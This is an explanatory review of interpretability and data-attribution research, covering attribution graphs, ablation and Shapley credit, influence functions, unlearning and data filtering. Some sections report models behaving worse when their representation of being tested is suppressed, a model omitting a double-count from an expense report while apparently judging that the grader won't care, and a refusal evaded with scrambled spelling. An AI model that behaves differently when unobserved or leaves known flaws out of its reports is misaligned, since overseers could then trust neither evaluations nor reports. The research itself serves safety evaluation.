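Addition is a good test because researchers can try every two-digit problem and see exactly when each feature is active. Ameisen and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "calc: 36+59=" and found three paths that run in parallel, rather than the school method of adding the last digits and carrying the 1.

One path handles only the last digits. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a feature for that combination, which promotes answers ending in 5. The other two paths estimate the size of the answer, one roughly and one more precisely, and together they activate features for a sum of about 92. The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

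The feature for "6 plus 9" is an intermediate step that the network can't skip. A feature's input is a sum of contributions from the two numbers. If a feature for "the sum is 5" received those contributions directly, its inputs for 1+4 and 2+3 would add up to the same total as its inputs for 1+3 and 2+4. So if it responded to both correct pairs, it would also have to respond to at least one of the wrong ones. The network therefore first detects particular combinations and then groups those with the same sum.

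Interventions mostly confirmed the graph. When the researchers suppressed the feature for a last digit of 6, the model confidently answered 98. The answer stayed about the same size, but its last digit became that of 9 plus 9. By the same logic, suppressing the feature for a last digit of 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91, so the researchers advise against reading too much into the exact numbers. Suppressing the rough size features disrupted the estimate of the sum but did not affect the last-digit path.

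Researchers can disrupt either the last-digit path or the size paths and leave the other mostly intact. But neither could produce 95 alone, so the output doesn't come from a single mechanism.

### How often tracing works

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples come from that quarter, and even these capture only a small fraction of what the model does.

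Some of the failures are relevant to safety. Ameisen and colleagues used scrambled spelling to ask Claude 3.5 Haiku for malware, and it refused. Almost all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph couldn't show what had led to the refusal. The graphs also leave out inactive features. The model has "can't answer" features that a familiar name suppresses, and explaining an invented answer requires knowing why those features were inactive.

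Holding the attention patterns fixed leaves another gap in the explanation. When the model correctly chose option B for the year the Second World War ended, the graph showed that a feature marking option B promoted the answer "B", but not how the model had identified 1945 as correct, because that happened in the attention layers.

Many researchers look for one circuit that explains a whole task, which assumes that a model handles every example the same way. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) instead groups examples that the model seems to process similarly, then looks for a circuit for each group. It reports that circuits for variants of one task can share few connections, and that a circuit found with one variant may fail to reproduce the model's behaviour on another. A safety evaluator who found a "refusal circuit" with one set of prompts would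 therefore have to check whether it also applies to other prompts.

Anthropic now also uses *natural language autoencoders*, which translate activations into short English descriptions that are easier to read than a graph with hundreds of nodes.

### Suppressing the representation of a test

A model might behave well in a safety evaluation only because it recognises the evaluation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports signs of such recognition in automated audits, which place the model in simulated situations. After excluding scenarios that mentioned testing, Anthropic found these signs in 7.6 per cent of the model's turns, mostly in the activations rather than the text. In ordinary coding work by Anthropic's staff, only 7 of about 2,700 turns had them.

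To find out whether such representations affect behaviour, Anthropic suppressed them in an earlier version of the model and repeated the audits. An automated pipeline generated pairs of similar prompts, one in which an agent recognised a test and one in which it didn't. The researchers subtracted the model's activations for one prompt from those for the other to get a vector for test awareness. They built two more vectors in the same way, one for signs of monitoring and one for agents that behave differently when observed. They suppressed the vectors during the audits about as strongly as they could without garbling the model's output.

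With the vectors suppressed, the model mentioned tests less often and misbehaved moderately more. Its willingness to help people misuse it rose most. Obedience to harmful instructions and deception of users rose less, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for deception. The model still misbehaved less than Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did without any intervention.

Any disturbance of the activations might change behaviour, so Anthropic also suppressed control vectors. It calls these "random", but it derived them from pairs of neutral sentences, such as one about a train arriving at a station and one about a train leaving. Suppressing them had effects that were small or not statistically significant, so the disturbance alone is unlikely to have caused the misbehaviour.

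These controls don't show that the test-awareness vector represents only awareness of tests. Prompts about tests may also seem more contrived or suspicious than the prompts they are paired with, and recognizing suspicious requests helps a model refuse harmful ones. If the vector also represents suspicion, suppressing it could increase cooperation with misuse even in a model with no representation of tests. The effect was also largest for misuse. A control vector for suspicious requests unrelated to testing would help separate the two explanations.

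Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes a related case but reports no comparable experiment. An early version of the model was auditing expenses, and the prompt did not mention grading. The model noticed that two rules applied to the same receipt, so adding both charges would count it twice. It wrote that it would include both and note the overlap. The natural language autoencoder translated the model's activations at that point as "the grader likely won't care". The final report gave the double-counted total without noting the overlap.

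A representation of a lenient grader may have caused the omission, but the readout shows only a correlation. Researchers could test for a causal link by suppressing the representation and seeing whether the note reappears. AISI, whose tests of Opus 5 appear in the same system card, considers it unclear whether models can act on test awareness that they don't mention. It therefore does not assume that good results in its tests will carry over to real use. When shown real usage data next to a synthetic imitation, Opus 5 identified which was which 95 per cent of the time, so it would at least have the information it needed to behave differently.

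### Harm features and the Hindi language

Suppressing a feature can also affect a capability that seems unrelated to it. In *When Safety Speaks a Language*, Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026) looked for features linked to harmful answers in three open models and eight languages. They used *sparse autoencoders*, which split a layer's activations into features much as a transcoder does. For each language, they picked the five features that best predicted harmful answers and the five that best identified the language.

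They measured overlap with the cosine between feature directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They found the closest language feature to each of the five harm features and averaged the five cosines. In the main experiment, they removed the five harm features while the models answered questions in Hindi.

| Model | Overlap of harm and language features | Share of output in Hindi | Highly fluent answers |
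|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.518 | Fell substantially | 76.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.541 | Fell substantially | 79.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.041 | Preserved | 95.4% |

All three models gave fewer harmful answers, but Llama and Qwen also lost some of their ability to answer in Hindi. In those two models, this intervention did not separate the harmfulness of Hindi answers from the use of Hindi. An evaluator who looked only at the rate of harmful answers might mistake some of the lost Hindi ability for improved safety.

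Upadhyaya and Sikdar say that models with more overlap lost more fluency. This isn't quite right, since Qwen had slightly more overlap than Llama and slightly more fluent answers. The results separate two models with high overlap from one with low overlap, but they don't establish a general rule for predicting side effects.

A second experiment adds some support. The researchers replaced harm features for Vietnamese with harm features for Chinese and removed the features linked to harmless answers. The share of output lines in Vietnamese fell by 61 percentage points in Qwen, where the safety features for the two languages overlapped by 0.81, but by less than half a percentage point in Llama, where the overlap was 0.03. The researchers could separate safety from language by using only safety features that were perpendicular to the language features, but this lost some of the safety benefit.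 The output stayed in Vietnamese, and harmful answers fell by 12.4 per cent instead of 20.4 per cent.

The contrast with Gemma could partly come from the autoencoders. Upadhyaya and Sikdar trained their own for Llama and Qwen but used published ones for Gemma, and different autoencoders can divide the same activations into different features. Upadhyaya and Sikdar also can't tell whether the contrast comes from the models' data, training or design. Five features at one layer are only a small sample of whatever makes an answer harmful.

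### When credits add up to 200 or to zero

The effect of removing a component does not reliably measure its share of the credit for an output. Suppose a model scores 100 on a task and two of its parts, A and B, are involved. If both are necessary, ablating either one lowers the score by 100 points, so their credits add up to 200. If either is sufficient, ablating one leaves the score unchanged because the other is enough to perform the task, so their credits add up to zero.

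Restoring a part gives the opposite answers. If the researcher starts with both parts disabled and restores only A, the score stays at 0 when both parts are necessary and rises to 100 when either is sufficient. The result of activation patching can therefore depend on whether the researcher copies clean activations into the corrupted run or corrupted activations into the clean run.

The *Shapley value*, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide winnings among cooperating players, makes the credits add up to the right total. One adds the parts in every possible order and averages how much each part raises the score when it joins. For part *i* in a set *N* of *n* parts, the value is

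*φ*ᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] · [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ],

where the sum covers every subset *S* of *N* that leaves out *i*, and *v*(*S*) is the score when only the parts in *S* work. With two parts, this becomes

*φ*_A = ½[*v*(A) − *v*(none)] + ½[*v*(AB) − *v*(B)].

A gets 50 whether both parts are necessary (½ × 0 + ½ × 100) or either is sufficient (½ × 100 + ½ × 0).

| | Both necessary | Either sufficient |
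|---|---|---|
| *v*(none) | 0 | 0 |
| *v*(A) | 0 | 100 |
| *v*(B) | 0 | 100 |
| *v*(AB) | 100 | 100 |
| Loss from ablating A | 100 | 0 |
| Shapley values of A and B | 50 and 50 | 50 and 50 |
| Interaction | +100 | −100 |

An engineer who wants to disable a dangerous ability must remove only one part if the parts need each other (the first column), but both if they can replace each other (the second). The Shapley values are the same in both cases, but the interaction term, *v*(AB) − *v*(A) − *v*(B) + *v*(none), is positive in the first and negative in the second.

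Shapley proved that his formula is the only one that meets certain conditions, such as giving interchangeable parts equal credit. But these are conditions for a fair division, and the result depends on what counts as a part. Suppose A and B are both necessary, and A consists of two pieces that are both necessary. If the analyst counts the pieces as separate parts, each of the three parts gets 33.3 points, so B's credit falls from 50 although nothing in the model has changed.

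Analysts face this choice with real models because features tend to be more specific in larger transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them. They found none, because each feature was active in only some of the contexts. An analyst could count these features as one part or as several.

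Testing every combination also takes a lot of computation, since *n* parts have 2ⁿ subsets, more than a million for 20 parts. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) explain in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* that existing methods decide which components belong in a circuit by measuring them individually. Ablating components one at a time can miss two that can substitute for each other.

### Self-repair and rival explanations

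When one part of a model is disabled, other parts can take over its function. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Some of its attention heads, the separate units of an attention layer, copy "Mary" to the output. When the researchers disabled all of these heads at once, the model's preference for the right name fell by only 5 per cent because other heads took over.

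In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) reported similar *self-repair*. When they ablated one attention layer, another often compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a method that randomly disables units during training, so dropout can't be the whole explanation.

Self-repair makes credit harder to assign. If B starts working only when A fails, A alone produced the output in the original forward pass. Yet ablation gives A no credit, and the Shapley value gives it half. An attribution graph would correctly give A all the credit because it follows the activations that occurred, but an engineer couldn't tell from the graph that removing A will fail to disable the ability. The usual interventions might not reveal this either. Ameisen and colleagues keep attention patterns fixed during their interventions, so a backup head can't compensate by attending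 to different words.

More than one explanation can also fit the same computation. Méloux and colleagues trained very small networks on logical functions such as XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. An algorithm can compute XOR as "at least one, but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". To check whether a network implements an algorithm, they match each step of the algorithm with a group of neurons. They then change the step and the neurons in the same way and compare the algorithm's output with the network's.

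In a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, both algorithms the researchers tried passed this check perfectly, each at several locations. When the researchers searched for circuits instead, they found many parts of the network that could compute XOR without error. Each of these circuits had several valid interpretations.

Checking so many candidates was possible only because the networks were tiny, and the result may not carry over to large language models. A large model has more places where a match could occur by chance, but an explanation of it also has to fit many more inputs. Still, a developer who has found one circuit that reproduces a harmful behaviour shouldn't assume it is the only one.

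### Bricks and mortar

The geneticist Richard Lewontin criticised attempts to say how much of a trait comes from genes and how much from the environment in *The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes* (1974). If two workers build a wall by laying bricks, we can count how many each laid. If one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, we cannot work out by counting how much of the wall each built.

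In a forward pass, some contributions add up and others work jointly. The effects on a single feature in an attribution graph add up, though only for one prompt and with the attention patterns fixed. The paths that add 36 and 59 are closer to the second kind, because they produce the answer together. We could assign half of the answer to the last-digit path, but we would learn less from that number than we did from the interventions.

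Lewontin thought causes could still be studied, by finding out how each genotype develops in each environment. The equivalent for a model is the full table of its scores with different parts removed. Méloux and colleagues mention a similarly practical standard, by which an explanation only has to predict a model's behaviour or help people control it. The experiment on Gemma was useful by that standard. Removing five features reduced harmful answers in Hindi and left the model's Hindi largely intact, even though nobody knows what share of the harm those features caused.

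But the intervention has to match the question. Suppressing one vector, with suitable controls, can show whether a representation of tests affects a model's cooperation with misuse. To find out how the model would behave if it never suspected a test, researchers would have to suppress every representation that could reveal a test, including any backups. If they suppressed only one representation and the model still behaved well, a backup might have taken its place.

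## Can a trait be traced to one part of the training?

To keep a trait out of the next model, a developer needs to know which training data produced the mechanism behind it, because the next model will have new weights but probably much of the same data. Even a complete account of a forward pass would not reveal this. Methods for finding out range from retraining the model, which is expensive but convincing, to scoring documents in advance, which takes minutes but provides weaker evidence.

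### Retraining with one ingredient left out

In *leave-one-out training*, researchers train one model on all the data and another with one ingredient left out, such as a dataset or a training stage. If only the first model has the trait, the model needed that ingredient to acquire it. The researchers also need a control model trained with an equal amount of random data removed, since less training of any kind can weaken a model.

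In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) did this with a small language model learning arithmetic. Half its data was web text and half was arithmetic in four formats. They tested it on 200 problems that required addition and then multiplication, an order that never occurred in training. Starting from a checkpoint that could solve 17 of the problems, they removed an eighth of the data and continued training. They removed either one whole arithmetic format, a quarter of the web text or a random sample of all the data. They averaged the results over three runs.

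| Data removed | Problems solved (of 200) |
|---|---|
| Random sample | 148 |
| A quarter of the web text | 163 |
| Verbal procedures | 144 |
| Code | 139 |
| Single facts, such as 88 × 2 = 176 | 126 |
| Worked examples | 0 |

The model clearly needed the worked examples. But these had the same format as the test, so without them the model may have lost the ability to answer in that format as well as some skill at arithmetic. Removing a quarter of the web text seemed to help, but it also raised the share of arithmetic in the data from 50 to 57 per cent. Any removal changes the proportions of what remains, so a gain doesn't prove that the removed data was harmful.

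Results also vary with the random initial weights and the order of the data, so researchers repeat the comparison with several random seeds. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, used five. For each of 15 grammatical patterns, they removed 60,000 sentences (about 2.5 per cent of the corpus) that a method needing less computation had flagged as influential, then retrained the model from scratch. For the control models, they removed random sentences of the same length and similar word frequency. In all five pairs, accuracy on the pattern fell further in the model trained without the flagged sentences than in the control. If the choice of sentences made no difference, this would happen by chance once in 32 times with five seeds and once in eight with three.

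The effects were also fairly specific. Removing the sentences flagged for one pattern lowered accuracy on that pattern by a median of 11.4 points and on the other patterns by 0.3. None of the flagged sentences contained the pattern, so an investigator who removed only examples that contained it would have missed them.

With four ingredients, leave-one-out training takes five runs, one with everything and one without each ingredient. This is enough if the effects add up. But if a model can learn to hack from either programming courses or security forums, both sources look irrelevant when removed one at a time, as interchangeable parts of a network do in ablation. To detect such interactions in general, researchers have to train on every combination, which takes up to 2^*k* runs for *k* ingredients. Four ingredients would take up to 16 runs, or 48 with three seeds each, which is impractical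 for a model whose pretraining takes months.

### Before and after a training stage

A developer who saved checkpoints can test the model before and after a training stage without retraining it. A trait present only afterwards must have appeared during that stage. Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, found such a trait in OLMo 2, an open model with 7 billion weights. The model refused harmful requests, but sometimes complied when the user added a harmless instruction such as "no more than 50 words". This almost never happened before the last training stage they examined, but afterwards the rate on their test prompts was 7.63 per cent.

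That stage was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers, one labelled as better than the other. To find the pairs responsible, Xiao and Aranguri used a form of *model diffing*, which compares the internal features of two versions of a model. They fed the earlier checkpoint its own answer to a prompt and then the later checkpoint's answer, and used the difference in average activations as a direction for the change in behaviour. They calculated a similar direction for each training pair by subtracting the activations for the rejected answer from those for the preferred one. A pair whose direction resembles the behaviour's direction probably pushed the model towards that behaviour.

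The method can also reveal changes that nobody was looking for. When the researchers grouped a random sample of prompts and pairs by similarity, one group involved bold headings, one involved longer replies to greetings, and one involved compliance with harmful requests. Many of the pairs in this last group were mislabeled, with the harmful answer marked as better than the refusal. The labels came from an automated process that used GPT-4o to grade answers from 20 models.

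Xiao and Aranguri then ranked all 378,341 pairs, either removed the top 30,000 or swapped their labels, and repeated the DPO stage.

| How pairs were chosen | Harmful answers after removal | After swapping labels |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 6.67% | 4.96% |
| Toxicity, as rated by a language model | 3.61% | 3.73% |
| Similarity of gradients | 5.78% | 2.51% |
| Similarity of activations | 2.86% | 1.66% |

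Swapping random labels also lowered the rate considerably, so part of the improvement from swapping did not depend on finding the right pairs. The removal results are easier to interpret. Removing random sets of three different sizes gave rates from 6.67 to 8.18 per cent, which suggests that a difference of one point could be chance, but the fall to 2.86 per cent is much larger. Since the labels serve as a reward in DPO, the researchers had in effect traced much of the trait to mistakes in the reward signal.

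Model diffing may look more reliable in the laboratory than it is in practice. Xiao and Aranguri cite work by Minder and colleagues showing that narrow fine-tuning leaves unusually clear traces in a model's activations. Finding a side effect of ordinary training on varied data, as in OLMo 2, is a harder and more realistic test.

### Estimating the effect of removal

Retraining a model without each document in turn could take millions of runs. *Influence functions* estimate the result from the finished model instead. Let *φ* measure a behaviour, such as the log-probability of a harmful answer, and let *L*(*z*) be the loss on training example *z*. The influence of *z* on the behaviour is

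*I*(*z*) = −∇*φ*ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*).

The gradient ∇*L*(*z*) gives the change in the loss on *z* as each weight increases, so training on *z* moves the weights in the opposite direction. ∇*φ* gives the effect of each weight on the behaviour. The Hessian *H*, a matrix of second derivatives, describes how sharply the average training loss curves as the weights change. Multiplying by its inverse reduces the effect of *z* in directions where the rest of the data strongly constrains the weights, and increases it where the constraint is weak.

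Suppose a model has two weights, with ∇*φ* = (2, 1) and ∇*L*(*z*) = (−1, −1). The curvature is 4 for the first weight and 0.5 for the second, so the influence is 2 × 1/4 + 1 × 1/0.5 = 0.5 + 2 = 2.5. The behaviour is more sensitive to the first weight, but most of the influence comes through the second because the other data barely constrains it. Removing *z* from a dataset of 1,000 examples would lower *φ* by about 2.5/1,000.

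The derivation assumes that training has reached the bottom of a bowl-shaped loss. Neural networks don't have such a loss, and developers usually stop training before it reaches a minimum. The Hessian of a model with a billion weights also has 10¹⁸ entries, so researchers have to approximate it.

In *Bergson*, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) tested how well several methods predict the results of retraining. They fine-tuned GPT-2 400 times on different subsets of the data and calculated the rank correlation between the predicted and observed changes in loss.

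| Method | Information used | Correlation with retraining |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Every training step | 0.98 |
| SOURCE | A few checkpoints | 0.39 |
| EK-FAC | Final model, with an approximate Hessian | 0.26 |
| TrackStar | Final model, with compressed gradients | 0.18 |

*MAGIC* (2025) introduced a method, also called MAGIC, that calculates influence exactly by differentiating through the whole training process. The method also worked on a safety-relevant capability. Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 7 billion weights on text related to biosecurity, then repeated the training without the 10 per cent of tokens that MAGIC had scored as most influential. The loss on biosecurity questions rose by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they removed random tokens instead.

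This accuracy doesn't extend to long training runs. When Lee and colleagues applied MAGIC to a run of 30,518 steps, the gradient it carries backwards grew by at least 0.4 per cent per step. That compounds to a factor of about 10⁵³, while standard 32-bit arithmetic can't represent numbers above about 10³⁸. Limiting the gradient's size prevented the overflow, but the correlation between MAGIC's predictions and the results of retraining was 0.17 to 0.22. Over windows of 100 steps in a larger model, the correlation was 0.86 to 0.99.

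Even accurate scores may apply only to one training run. When Lee and colleagues changed the seed, the batch size or the training algorithm, the new rankings of individual blocks of text had almost no correlation with the originals (at most 0.09), but the patterns for whole families of data recurred. Investigators can therefore be more confident that worked examples matter as a group than that a particular one does.

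Reading the highest-scoring documents can also mislead. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) looked at the ten sentences that scored highest for a fact such as "Paris is the capital of France". In a model trained on Wikipedia, 66 per cent of these sentences mentioned only one of the two names, and 19 per cent mentioned both. A sentence that mentions only Paris may still help the model learn the fact, but a reader looking for the fact's source would probably dismiss it.

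### Which bad advice causes misalignment?

In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) used influence functions to trace emergent misalignment to individual training examples. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, after which about 45 per cent of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. They then removed a fifth of the examples and retrained with 12 seeds.

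Removing a random fifth of the examples hardly changed the rate. Removing the most influential fifth lowered it to about 40 per cent, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55 per cent, presumably because the remaining examples had a stronger effect on average. Removing the examples that a safety classifier called WildGuard rated most harmful made no significant difference.

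So the influence scores were informative, but no small group of examples was responsible for the misalignment. Training on a random 5 per cent of the data, about 300 examples, produced roughly the full rate of misalignment. Even models trained only on low-scoring examples became misaligned. Those models also learned the narrow task less well, giving bad advice in just under 80 per cent of their answers in that field, down from about 95 per cent, so some of the difference in misalignment may reflect how thoroughly a model learned to give bad advice. Paulo and colleagues could not explain what made certain examples influential. Overconfident and clearly wrong advice tended to score higher, but selecting examples by these properties had less effect than selecting them by influence score.

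The ranking depended on the model too. Scores from different seeds of one model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. Between models, the correlation was mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for advice about cars and sometimes negative for advice about careers and education. Filtering OLMo's data with another model's scores worked less well than filtering it with OLMo's own scores.

### Screening data with persona vectors

In 2025, Chen and colleagues proposed using *persona vectors* to find harmful examples before a developer trains a model on them. Persona vectors are directions in a model's activations that represent character traits such as sycophancy. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), software can extract such a vector from a plain description of the trait. One way is to have the model answer questions with and without the trait and take the difference between the average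 activations in the two cases.

To screen a training example, the developer compares its answer with the one the model would give already. If *v* is the persona vector and *a* stands for the average activations, the *projection difference* is

*v* · [*a*(training answer) − *a*(model's own answer)].

Suppose the trait's direction is *v* = (0.6, 0.8) and a training answer has activations (3, 4), so its projection onto *v* is 5. If the model's own answer has activations (2, 1), its projection is 2. The difference is 3, which predicts that training on the example will push the model towards the trait. If the model's own answer also has a projection of 5, the difference is zero and the model learns nothing new about the trait from the example. Xiao and Aranguri report that Chen and colleagues found strong correlations between such projections and the changes in behaviour after training.

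In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) show that the projection difference roughly approximates an influence function. It is faster because it leaves out the Hessian and the way activations depend on the weights. Scoring 1,000 examples took 142 seconds with the projection difference and 1,161 seconds with influence functions, not counting the time to approximate the Hessian. A simpler version of the projection difference, which doesn't subtract the model's own answer, took 57 seconds.

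Kowal and colleagues tested these filters on datasets that were half harmless and half bad, and retrained the models after filtering. The persona filters did well when the data resembled the test questions, as with medical advice and offensive opinions. They were less reliable for mathematical mistakes, where the simpler version sometimes failed completely to find the bad examples. The best method overall combined a persona vector with the full influence calculation, but it was as slow as influence functions.

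The simple filter also worked on real conversation data. Training on all of the data raised a model's instruction-following score from 38 to 67, but also raised its "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on only the 5 per cent of conversations that the filter rated safest gave the same instruction-following score and an evil score of 0.8. These evil scores are all low, so the experiment doesn't show how well the filter would prevent a serious problem.

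### Harmless-looking data, redundancy and earlier stages

In subliminal learning, each example looks harmless and has only a tiny effect. Liu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.05 to 0.27 between the preference gap of individual number sequences and the change in the student after one training step. When they sorted the sequences into ten groups by preference gap and trained a student on each group for 200 steps, the correlation between a group's average gap and the student's drift was 0.77 to 0.85. A filter could therefore identify suspicious batches more reliably than individual sequences. But calculating the gap requires the teacher's secret instruction, so an investigator must already suspect the right trait.

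Redundant documents cause a different problem, because removing some of them may change nothing. Sindlinger and colleagues removed from Wikipedia every sentence that mentioned both names in a fact, and sentences that mentioned only one if that name was fairly rare. After retraining, accuracy on well-documented facts fell by only 3.2 percentage points, from 20.5 per cent. The retrained model got 261 facts wrong that the original had got right, about 40 per cent of the original's correct answers. Gains on other facts partly offset these losses, in part because removing sentences about Warsaw made Warsaw a less likely wrong answer to other questions. Still, the retrained model got most of the original's correct answers right without the sentences that seemed to teach them. The researchers trained each model only once, so some of these gains and losses may be chance.

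The effect of a training stage can also depend on earlier training. Lee and colleagues pretrained one model on code and another on web text, then gave both the same 800 steps of mathematics training. The model pretrained on code solved 130 of the 200 test problems, and the other solved 26. Without any arithmetic in training, neither kind of model solved any. Someone comparing the code model's checkpoints before and after the mathematics stage would credit that stage with all 130 problems, although the model would have solved 104 fewer if it had been pretrained on web text instead. There is no single correct way to divide the credit between the two stages, just as there is none when two components are both necessary for an output.

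### What an outside evaluator can establish

An evaluator who can only send prompts to a finished model can establish that it has a trait and find which prompts bring it out. If the previous version is still available, the evaluator can also check whether the trait is new. But successive releases usually differ in data, training methods and size at once, so comparing them rarely reveals which change caused the trait.

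Access to the final weights helps only a little in tracing a trait to one part of the training. Influence functions also need the training documents, and Quirke and colleagues note that MAGIC and SOURCE need intermediate checkpoints as well. Outsiders studying models such as Llama and Qwen can therefore use these two methods only on fine-tuning they do themselves. If a developer publishes both the pretrained model and the finished one, an evaluator can compare their features and attribute a difference to post-training as a whole, but not to a particular dataset or reward.

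Outsiders can also fine-tune an open model on the kind of data they suspect. This can show that such data could cause a trait, but not that it did so in the developer's model. The weak agreement between models in the career-advice experiment is a reason for caution about applying results from one model to another. Xiao and Aranguri needed OLMo 2's preference data, training code and intermediate checkpoints to trace its trait to mislabelled pairs. They describe OLMo as the only recent, competitive family of open models to release all of these.

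AISI could measure Claude Mythos Preview's hacking skill without knowing how it arose. The skill was reportedly a by-product of other training, such as coding. Testing that explanation would require retraining the model without that other training, or at least comparing checkpoints saved during training. Outsiders have neither the data nor the checkpoints to do this.

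## Can one capability be removed while the rest stays?

The most direct way to test whether abilities can be separated by intervening on a model is to remove one and measure the rest. For example, a developer could remove hazardous virology knowledge, then test the model on virology, medicine and history. If only the virology score falls, the abilities are separable, at least by that method. The history score will probably hold steady under almost any removal method. Medical ability is harder to preserve because it may rely on much of what the model has learned about virology.

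The *forget set* is the material a model should lose, and the *retain set* is the material it should still handle well. A developer can train a finished model to get worse at the forget set (unlearning) or keep that material out of training (data filtering). The developer can also train on everything but confine what the model learns from the forget set to weights that can be deleted later, as in gradient routing.

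### Unlearning after training

MaxEnt, a typical unlearning method, trains the model to assign equal probability to every possible next token on text from the forget set. It also trains the model as usual on the retain set to preserve its other capabilities. This takes little compute because it needs no new pretraining run.

The protection is incomplete. Su (2026), in *PreUnlearn*, found that unlearning did the most damage to knowledge close to the forget set and less to more distant subjects, but the damage extended beyond the domain. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) reports a similar pattern in the model's activations. Among the examples the model was supposed to keep, its answers changed most on those closest to the forget set. Emergent misalignment also depended on distance from the training data, so quite different side effects may spread in similar ways.

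Su found that measures comparing the forget set with the test material helped predict some of this damage before any unlearning. *What Should LLMs Forget* proposes giving nearby examples extra weight in the part of training that protects the retain set.

A bigger problem is that removed knowledge often returns with little retraining. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) quote earlier work explaining that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" around abilities that are still there. A model may therefore do badly on a test of hazardous knowledge without having lost that knowledge, so researchers now often retrain a model briefly after a removal and test it again.

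### Filtering the training data

O'Brien and colleagues tried to stop models from learning hazardous biology at all. They removed every pretraining document that contained at least two terms from a list of keywords, 8.4 per cent of the total. In one version, they used a classifier to restore harmless documents for the last stage of training. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on the filtered data. These models did badly on questions about hazardous biology, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities. The models also withstood more than ten times as much retraining as models with safeguards added after training.

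The models could still use hazardous information when it was in the prompt. Filtering had removed the knowledge but not the general skill of using such knowledge, which a model can also learn from harmless text.

A filter that leaves unrelated abilities intact may still weaken closely related ones, because a broad filter also removes harmless biology. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) notes that the classifier from *Deep Ignorance* caught 98 per cent of hazardous documents, but only 44 per cent of the documents it flagged were hazardous. Most of the harmless documents it flagged were presumably about neighbouring subjects.

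Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested whether filtering training data could remove a model's medical capability while keeping its capability in biology, a neighbouring subject. They filtered single tokens as well as whole documents, because a model can learn from short passages in documents about something else. GPT-2, for example, picked up some French from occasional French phrases in English documents. In token filtering, the developer leaves the medical tokens out of the loss, or replaces them with a blank marker, and trains on the rest of the document. Among models with the same loss on medical text, those trained with token filtering predicted biology text better than those trained with document filtering.

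After token filtering, the largest model tested, with 1.8 billion weights, scored around chance on two medical exams. Its scores on biology and other subjects did not noticeably fall. Since medicine and biology are closely related, this is good evidence that filtering can separate neighbouring subjects. But smaller models were too weak for these exams even without filtering, so the largest one probably had little knowledge of advanced biology that filtering could have damaged.

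Rathi and Radford estimate that an unfiltered model could match the largest filtered model's loss on medical text with 1/7,000 of the training compute. For document filtering, the figure is about 1/30. The 1/7,000 estimate is probably an extrapolation, because the largest model used only about 900 times as much compute as the smallest, which had 61 million weights. The 900-fold figure assumes that compute grows with the square of model size, as it roughly does in such experiments.

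Filtering pretraining data produces a model with a fixed set of abilities, so a developer who wants to offer virology capabilities to approved laboratories and withhold them from everyone else has to pretrain two models.

### Giving a subject its own weights

*Gradient routing*, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024, controls which weights learn from which text. Shilov and colleagues developed a version called *Selective Gradient Masking* (SGTM) and used it to remove knowledge of biology from a model with 254 million weights trained on English Wikipedia. In each layer, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP units for biology.

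When the model trains on an article labelled as biology, the whole network makes the prediction, but only the reserved weights change. For a tenth of the other articles, the researchers switch off the reserved weights so that the rest of the network learns to work without them. They treat the remaining articles as unlabelled and let all the weights learn from them. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

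They compared this with two filters. A weak filter removed only the biology articles, and a strict one also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. With all three methods, the model did worse on these neighbouring subjects than a model trained on everything. This was true even of the weak filter, which kept every article on those subjects, so the biology articles had evidently been helping the model predict text about medicine and chemistry.

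SGTM did more damage to the neighbouring subjects than the weak filter and less than the strict one, but it removed more biology than either. It also slightly worsened performance on general subjects, by as much as losing about 5 per cent of the training compute would. Relearning biology after SGTM took as much retraining as after strict filtering, and about seven times as much as after the unlearning method RMU.

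SGTM can do better than a filter partly because it still works when some labels are missing. In a separate experiment, Shilov and colleagues tried to remove Spanish from a model trained on English and Spanish stories. They left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled, but the weights not reserved for Spanish learned only as much Spanish from them as an ordinary model would from 965,000 tokens, or 0.7 per cent of that number. Once the reserved weights had specialised in Spanish, unlabelled Spanish text mostly changed those weights too, an effect researchers call *absorption*.

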